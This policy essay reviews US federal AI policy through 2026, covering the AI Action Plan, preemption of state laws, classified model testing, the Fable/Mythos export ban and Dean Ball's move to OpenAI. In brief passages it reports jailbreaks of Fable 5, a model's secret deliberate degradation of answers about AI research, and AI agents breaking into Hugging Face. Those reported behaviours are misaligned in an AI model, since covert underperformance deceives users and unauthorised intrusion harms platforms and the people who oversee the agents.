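| Develop a benchmark for detecting faked evidence | Grants and prizes for forensic tools | No similar proposal |
| Help states retrain workers displaced by AI | No similar proposal | Guidance on who qualifies, and use of "rapid response" programmes |
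| Exempt some data centre work from full environmental review | No similar proposal | Exemptions for data centres and their power sources |
| Invest in automated laboratories | No similar proposal | Robotic laboratories, at $20–40 million |
| Explore location checks on exported chips | No similar proposal | A feasibility study of location checks |
| Evaluate Chinese AI models | No similar proposal | Tests of foreign open models such as DeepSeek |

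FAI's proposals on retraining are especially close to the plan's. Both FAI and the White House wanted officials to clarify when workers displaced by AI count as "dislocated", a category in federal employment law, and both wanted to use the states' rapid response programmes. Comparing FAI with Mercatus is a little unfair to Mercatus, since FAI was writing for this particular plan and Mittelsteadt was writing before the 2024 election. Mercatus had also published separate briefs on worker training and materials science. Even so, FAI has the better-documented claim to most of these specific measures. It was not the only group proposing them, though, as IFP found that location checks on chips and exemptions from environmental review were both common proposals.

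### Safety, and the missing proposal

The plan's objectives on AI safety match Ball's own interests better than the Mercatus brief. The plan gives the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body at NIST that evaluates AI models, the job of testing the most advanced systems for national security risks. Ball had publicly defended CAISI under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute, and had suggested security tests of this kind. Here too, others had similar ideas. FAI wanted the institute to develop voluntary evaluations, and Chilson and Smith had suggested calling it the AI Standards Institute.

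IFP has a good claim to the plan's proposal on interpretability, which is research into how AI models work internally. It had called for a "grand challenge" on the scale of the Human Genome Project, and thought defence agencies could coordinate it. The plan recommends a programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to study interpretability, how to control AI systems and how to make them harder to attack. The plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer. It presents this mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence, an argument IFP had also made.

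The biosecurity section is stricter. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen the sequences and verify their customers. The government would enforce this instead of relying on the institutions' word. Mittelsteadt's brief has nothing comparable. The measure applies only to federally funded institutions, but it is still a precaution against attacks that may never happen, so it fits poorly with permissionless innovation.

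The plan omits private governance, Ball's main policy idea from his last months at Mercatus. None of its recommendations mentions licensing private standards bodies or protecting certified developers from lawsuits. The closest is a suggestion that regulators explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. In a related proposal to the White House, Chilson and Smith had suggested that Congress protect developers from other regulations if they followed a set of light-touch practices. Private governance would have needed legislation, which helps explain its absence. The plan also omits the measures that Ball and Kokotajlo had proposed in 2024, such as published safety cases and whistleblower protections, although the White House could at least have endorsed them.

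### Government direction of the market

Other recommendations are hard to reconcile with market liberalism. The Department of Commerce would invite groups of companies to propose export packages of American chips, models and software. It would choose among the proposals, and public lenders such as the Export-Import Bank would help arrange deals. The government would also monitor chip exports more closely and put new controls on components of chipmaking machines. R Street, one of the most committed free-market groups, had warned against overreach on export controls, arguing that the United States can't hold back all of China's progress by limiting American innovation. The White House instead sided with FAI and IFP on chips.

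The plan also says the government should contract only with large language model developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Trump made this binding in Executive Order 14319, the "woke AI" order, which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Nothing in Mittelsteadt's brief supports such a requirement, and his advice to regulate conduct instead of models weighs against it.

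Free-market critics of the plan included writers at the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Reason magazine, and Mittelsteadt, who had moved to the Cato Institute. From a free-market point of view, the administration was removing some rules while giving officials new ways to steer the industry. Officials have a good deal of discretion in deciding which export packages deserve loans or which chatbots are neutral, and companies will lobby them over those decisions. Ball had made much the same argument about AI regulators in his public choice essays.

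Defenders can reply that every government has to decide what it buys, and that the order doesn't stop anyone from selling a biased model to other customers. Export controls also serve national security, which most market liberals accept as a proper task of government. This reply is stronger for chips than for chatbots, because a company often sells versions of one model to everyone, so a condition on federal contracts can change what private customers get.

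### State AI laws and federal money

The plan's recommendation on state AI laws followed a defeat in Congress. The House had passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill, and the Senate's version tied it to federal broadband money. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Three weeks later, the White House recommended a weaker measure that it could try without new legislation. Andrews, a reporter for a privacy professionals' association, described the plan as including "another attempt" to stop the states (*White House unveils AI Action Plan*).

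The clause covers federal programmes that fund AI-related work and let the agency choose who gets the money. OMB would make sure that these agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when they award funds, and limit funding if the state's rules might make that funding less effective. America's AI Action Plan also says that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws that aren't unduly restrictive, but it doesn't define either term. State laws would stay in force, unlike under a moratorium, but a state might lose money by keeping them. The plan separately recommends that the Federal Communications Commission assess whether state AI rules interfere with its work.

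Ball had wanted Congress to preempt state regulation of AI models since 2024, and R Street asked for preemption or a temporary moratorium. Chilson and Smith came closest to what the White House proposed. They wanted agencies to specify when a state's AI rules would make it ineligible for federal money, and to give faster permits to projects in AI-friendly states. The aim of this clause fits Ball's earlier work, but its method looks more like the Abundance Institute's.

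### Business and consumer reactions

Business leaders mostly liked the plan. The American Presidency Project has a collection of favourable statements about it. In one, Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, called the plan "quite strong" and praised its focus on the benefits of AI. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, supported its proposals on infrastructure, permits and training.

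Consumer groups were less happy, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Public Knowledge, which campaign on privacy and technology users' rights. The consumer case against the plan starts with its treatment of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects the public from unfair and deceptive business practices. The White House wanted a review of every FTC investigation begun under Biden, to ensure none relied on a theory of liability that would "unduly burden" AI innovation. The review would also cover final orders and settlements, and the government would try to change or cancel those it considered too burdensome. Combined with the pressure on states, this could leave people with fewer protections against harmful AI and no new federal law in their place.

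The best defense of the FTC review is that fraud and discrimination would remain illegal, and that a bad settlement with one company can discourage many others from offering useful products. Mercatus researchers have long preferred to rely on existing law, but that approach depends on agencies being willing to enforce it. Mittelsteadt had asked the government to strengthen enforcement and give agencies adequate budgets and staff, and the FTC review could easily weaken enforcement instead.

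## Federal AI policy after the plan and Ball's response to it

The AI Action Plan recommended work to agencies but could not make them do it. A year later the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, checked how far they had got. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) sorts the plan's 103 recommendations by their status on 27 August 2026:

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
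|---|---|---|
| Completed administrative output | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

The auditors gave credit only for work that the public could verify, so the 33 recommendations in the last row are not necessarily all failures. Agencies may have done some of the work in secret, particularly on security. For the seven completed recommendations, an agency has published or set up something, but that does not mean it has achieved results. The Department of Labor, for example, announced about $50 million in retraining grants, but the money will not help workers until they have taken the courses. The Wilson Center, whose reservations are more convincing because it admires the plan, found far more evidence of guidance, task forces and calls for applications than of trained workers, working infrastructure or completed deals.

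The White House announced more than 90 policy actions when it published the plan. The Wilson Center counted 103 and does not explain how it reached that number. The figures don't strictly conflict, and the gap probably comes from how each counted recommendations that overlap or contain several tasks. A different count would change the percentages slightly but not the general picture.

### Model tests, computing power and permits

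CAISI's model evaluations are among the plan's most tangible results. CAISI published reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with Britain's AI Security Institute, a preliminary study of Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. All three are Chinese models, the kind FAI had wanted tested. But the Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use the results when they buy software or protect infrastructure. According to Lawfare, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2026 that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put a new security order into effect. CAISI kept testing internally.

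The government has created neither the spot market nor the forward market proposed for computing power, the part of the recommendation most likely to appeal to a Mercatus economist. In August 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA and six financial institutions announced plans for platforms to finance computing equipment, but the plans still depended on final agreements, and the platforms are mainly a way to attract investors. Researchers have instead gained access through a subsidy that the government has expanded, the National AI Research Resource. This programme shares donated and public computing power and has supported more than 600 research teams.

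Data centre permitting falls somewhere in between. Under Order 14318, one of the three that Trump signed with the plan, agencies brought an expansion of the QTS data centre in Richmond, and later a campus in Ohio, into FAST-41, a federal scheme for coordinating permits on large projects. The Department of Energy also chose four federal sites for a first round of data centres, and another agency picked a company to negotiate a lease at a nuclear site in South Carolina. As the Wilson Center points out, none of this yet shows that permits arrive faster or that a new data centre is running because of the plan. Faster permitting is still a move towards the Mercatus approach, since it removes a barrier and leaves companies to decide what to build.

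At a business conference on 31 March 2026, Ball said he was happy with how the plan's implementation was going and singled out exports and the government's own use of AI, as Dallas Innovates' *Dean Ball Helped Write America's AI Action Plan* reported. Both examples look weaker in the audit. By late August the Department of Commerce had received 78 applications for its export programme but had not publicly named a winning package. Agencies had new ways to buy AI, but the Government Accountability Office found that four agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their purchases.

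### The campaign against state AI laws

The administration went further on state laws than the plan had. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a process for identifying state AI laws to challenge and tied federal grants to that process, much as the plan's state-funding clause had suggested. The order does not itself cancel any state law, according to *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, by the law firm Baker Botts. It relies on lawsuits, new readings of existing federal statutes, and conditions on federal funding. On 9 January 2026 Attorney General Pam Bondi created an AI Litigation Task Force at the Justice Department to bring the lawsuits.

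The task force won its first case quickly. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Colorado on 9 April over the state's AI Act, the law on algorithmic discrimination that Ball had criticised in 2024. According to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026), the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days after that, the court blocked enforcement altogether, and state legislators then advanced a narrower replacement. This was a victory for opponents of such laws, but Colorado gave way so fast that the case is weak evidence of how the task force would fare against a state that fought back.

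The third step came on 20 March 2026, when the White House published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and asked Congress for a national standard that would preempt some state AI laws. States would keep specified powers over matters such as child protection, zoning and their own purchasing. The framework also proposed more regulatory sandboxes, a long-standing Mercatus idea. Ball told the Dallas audience that the framework was an important part of fulfilling the plan. He still worried about a patchwork of state rules, although he didn't think it would stop AI from spreading.

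These measures bring policy closer to the Mercatus approach in the number of new AI rules companies would face, but the method fits that approach less well. Under the order, federal officials decide which state laws are too burdensome, and a state that disagrees may lose money or end up in court. The Senate had rejected a moratorium on state AI laws only five months before the order. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal move to preempt state laws since December 2025 and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The framework is less open to this objection because it leaves preemption to Congress.

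### Ball's own preemption bill

Ball had drafted a bill of his own in the autumn of 2025, soon after he left government. He presented it in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* as the Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act, and it offered companies a temporary break from state laws in return for disclosure:

- Developers that spend heavily on AI research would have to publish how they test for and reduce the most serious risks.
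- Developers of widely used language models would have to publish a model specification, a document that sets out how a model should behave and any biases or limits its developer has imposed. An annex would explain what they change for children.
- For three years, states could not pass laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health.
- General laws on fraud, privacy, civil rights and consumer protection would still apply, as would the common law, under which courts award damages for injuries.

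The ban on state laws would expire after three years, but the disclosure duties would be permanent. States could still decide how their own agencies, schools and mental health professionals use AI.

Two of these duties resemble measures that Ball and Kokotajlo had proposed in 2024 and that the plan left out. Ball based the rule on model specifications partly on the disclosure idea in the "woke AI" order. His view of lawsuits had changed more. At Mercatus he had proposed protection from lawsuits as the main reward for developers who joined his private governance scheme. Now he thought the common law would probably serve the country well for several years. He told the Dallas audience that he used to want as many liability shields as possible, but had come to value the way courts build up knowledge case by case. But he thought neither courts nor markets could be expected to prevent catastrophes,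 so he supported SB 53, California's 2025 law on safety disclosure by frontier developers.

Preemption works best when people agree on what should replace the state rules, and Ball admitted that the lack of such agreement on AI was the weak point in his bill. He took this argument from Charlie Bullock, a legal scholar who later applied it to Congress.

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It too would suspend state laws for three years, and one safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). The matching three-year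 terms are weak evidence of Ball's influence, since a short suspension was an obvious compromise once the ten-year moratorium had failed. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework for frontier AI so far, but thought its preemption so sweeping that the bill would do more harm than good as written.

By early December 2026 Congress had still not passed a preemption law. Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections and would take over in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Klaassen, Klonick and Smith judged that the result would not end the patchwork of state laws but might lead to a federal standard.

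### Classified tests and a halted model

Washington's attitude changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Bullock writes that the administration had spent months dismissing national security worries about AI before this. On 2 June Trump signed Order 14409. The official text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the following system:

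1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. Developers and the government choose together which partners get early access, so that hospitals, banks and utilities, for example, can strengthen their defences.

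Trump justified the order by saying that advanced AI makes the country stronger but creates new security problems, and that the government needs to work with industry to protect its computer systems. The order describes the access scheme as voluntary and says that nothing in that section authorises compulsory licensing. On paper, it respects permissionless innovation, but it moves away from the AI Action Plan's arrangement, in which CAISI, a civilian body, led the testing. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, now has only a consultative role in the classified process.

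Three days later Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, on AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents it as a way to adopt the best commercial and open-source AI quickly while keeping people accountable. Much of this follows the plan. But the memorandum also directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) notes. This gives officials wide discretion over suppliers. Another memorandum, NSPM-12, covers cloud security for national security systems and raises fewer concerns about such discretion.

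Later in June the Department of Commerce barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, wherever they were. The ban came after some of Anthropic's partners found jailbreaks, or ways around a model's safeguards, for Fable 5, a version of Mythos with protections against misuse that was already on sale. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it had to switch off both models for every customer to comply. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice reposted by the software developer Willison (2026).

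David Sacks, who had recently left his White House post, defended the decision. He argued that if Fable's safeguards fail, people who should not have Mythos's powers will get them. The argument is serious, especially since Anthropic itself had stressed how dangerous Mythos could be. The decision's legal basis was weaker. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners in general. Commerce also didn't explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. According to another article in Lawfare, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

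The export control is further from the Mercatus approach than any other measure in this period. Officials withdrew a product because of what someone might do with it, a kind of precaution Thierer warns against in his book. A defender of the control could reply that it makes little sense to wait for proof of harm if the first proof would be an attack on a hospital.

### Ball's objections

Ball accepted much of that reply. He had proposed government security tests himself, but he objected to how the government conducted them. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, he wrote that there was "no actual policy to criticize", only two hostile parties with different stories. Senior officials had played down Mythos, praised OpenAI for releasing a comparable model widely, and promised in writing that there would be no licensing. By those standards, Anthropic was free to release Fable. Ball still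 thought the company was naive to act on them in the middle of its dispute with the Pentagon, and wrote that both sides were making matters worse.

Ball concluded that a frontier developer now needs the government's approval in practice, whatever the order says. On 26 June, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that events had proved him right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also appeared to be limited to a few American companies at the government's request. If so, that supports his view better than the Fable case, which might have been a feud with one company. A few days earlier, in a remark reproduced in the blog post *The Once and Future Fable 4*, he had guessed that the whole American industry was holding back new releases.

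In a podcast interview quoted in Richmond's *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI Could Lead to 'Very Scary Outcomes'* (2026), Ball also warned that classified testing by intelligence agencies could lead to the government controlling who may use the best models. He thought that would threaten civil liberties under a president of either party. His impression was that about 15 people were improvising this policy.

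Ball's remedy was a law. In *Leviathan Waking* he compared the Fable decision with the work of the Food and Drug Administration, which has to explain in writing why it rejects a drug and whose decisions companies can appeal. Following Gillian Hadfield, he wanted elected politicians to decide what is fair and how much risk the public will accept, and competing private bodies, rather than an agency like the FDA, to make the technical judgements. His example of a question for politicians was Anthropic's initial decision to make Fable secretly give worse answers to some questions about AI research, which he thought anyone could see was unfair without an audit. How dangerous a jailbreak is was a technical question, and White House officials had to answer it with little time or expertise and a grudge against Anthropic.

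This combines the private governance scheme from his last months at Mercatus with the case he and Ramakrishnan made for regulating companies instead of models. In the version summarised by the AI education company SmarterX, government-certified auditors would check each developer against its own published safety framework. The Fable affair also strengthened the warning about panicked rule-making in a reader's comment on his 2024 essay on AI regulators. Ball later made a similar prediction in an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, saying that governments would build much of frontier AI governance "in a state of crisis", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

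### The move to OpenAI

Ball started at OpenAI on 6 July 2026, less than a month after those essays. He reports to Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, and his Strategic Futures team works on legislative proposals and OpenAI's internal governance. He remains a nonresident senior fellow at FAI. Graves and Bodach, who run FAI, called the change "closer to an expansion of our relationship than an exit" in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) linked the appointment to OpenAI's preparations to sell shares to the public.

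Later that month, Ball quarreled publicly with people he had once worked alongside after he said on X that the administration would eventually decide that its "best strategy" was to make Chinese AI models legally risky for American companies to use. Sacks asked whether he was advocating regulatory capture, in which a company bends the rules to its own advantage, since OpenAI would gain from such a policy. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, called Ball the "supreme village idiot" of AI. Ball had argued that agencies sent companies a message when they barred their own staff from Chinese models, and Michael replied that they had done so through a democratic process. Ball then explained that he had been making a prediction and did not think that discouraging Chinese AI in this way was a good idea, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball*.

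The Revolving Door Project makes a broader complaint in its profile of Ball, noting that OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and that preemption of state laws is a priority for both the company and Ball. It also lists former FAI staff and fellows at CAISI, the State Department and the National Security Council. The list is better evidence of FAI's connections in Washington than of Ball's motives. He was calling for preemption in 2024, about two years before OpenAI hired him, so the job cannot explain his view. The job does give that view a richer backer, and it gives OpenAI someone who knows how the White House writes policy.

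OpenAI's answer is that it hired a critic, and Kwon told Axios that he and Ball would not always agree and that this was a good thing. Ball's posts on OpenAI's new policy blog carry a note that the views are his own. In the first post, *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) named concentration of power as the most serious long-run risk from AI and wrote that no company or small group of companies should control the economy. He mentioned a recent incident in which AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, but did not mention that the agents were OpenAI's, a fact the Crimson included in its report on his lecture. The omission is small, but it is the kind that critics of such moves worry about.

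Some of Ball's principles would fit in at Mercatus. He wants people to be responsible for how they misuse technology, and collective action to be "as narrow and modest as possible". He is less sure that the wider liberal tradition will survive. In *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from the Harvard lecture, Ball (2026) turned from urgent security problems to the larger question of how people can keep control of their institutions. In the lecture he rejected the idea that machines must end up running companies and governments, but he conceded that if companies run by AI begin to outcompete those run by people, many basic principles of liberalism may have to be abandoned.
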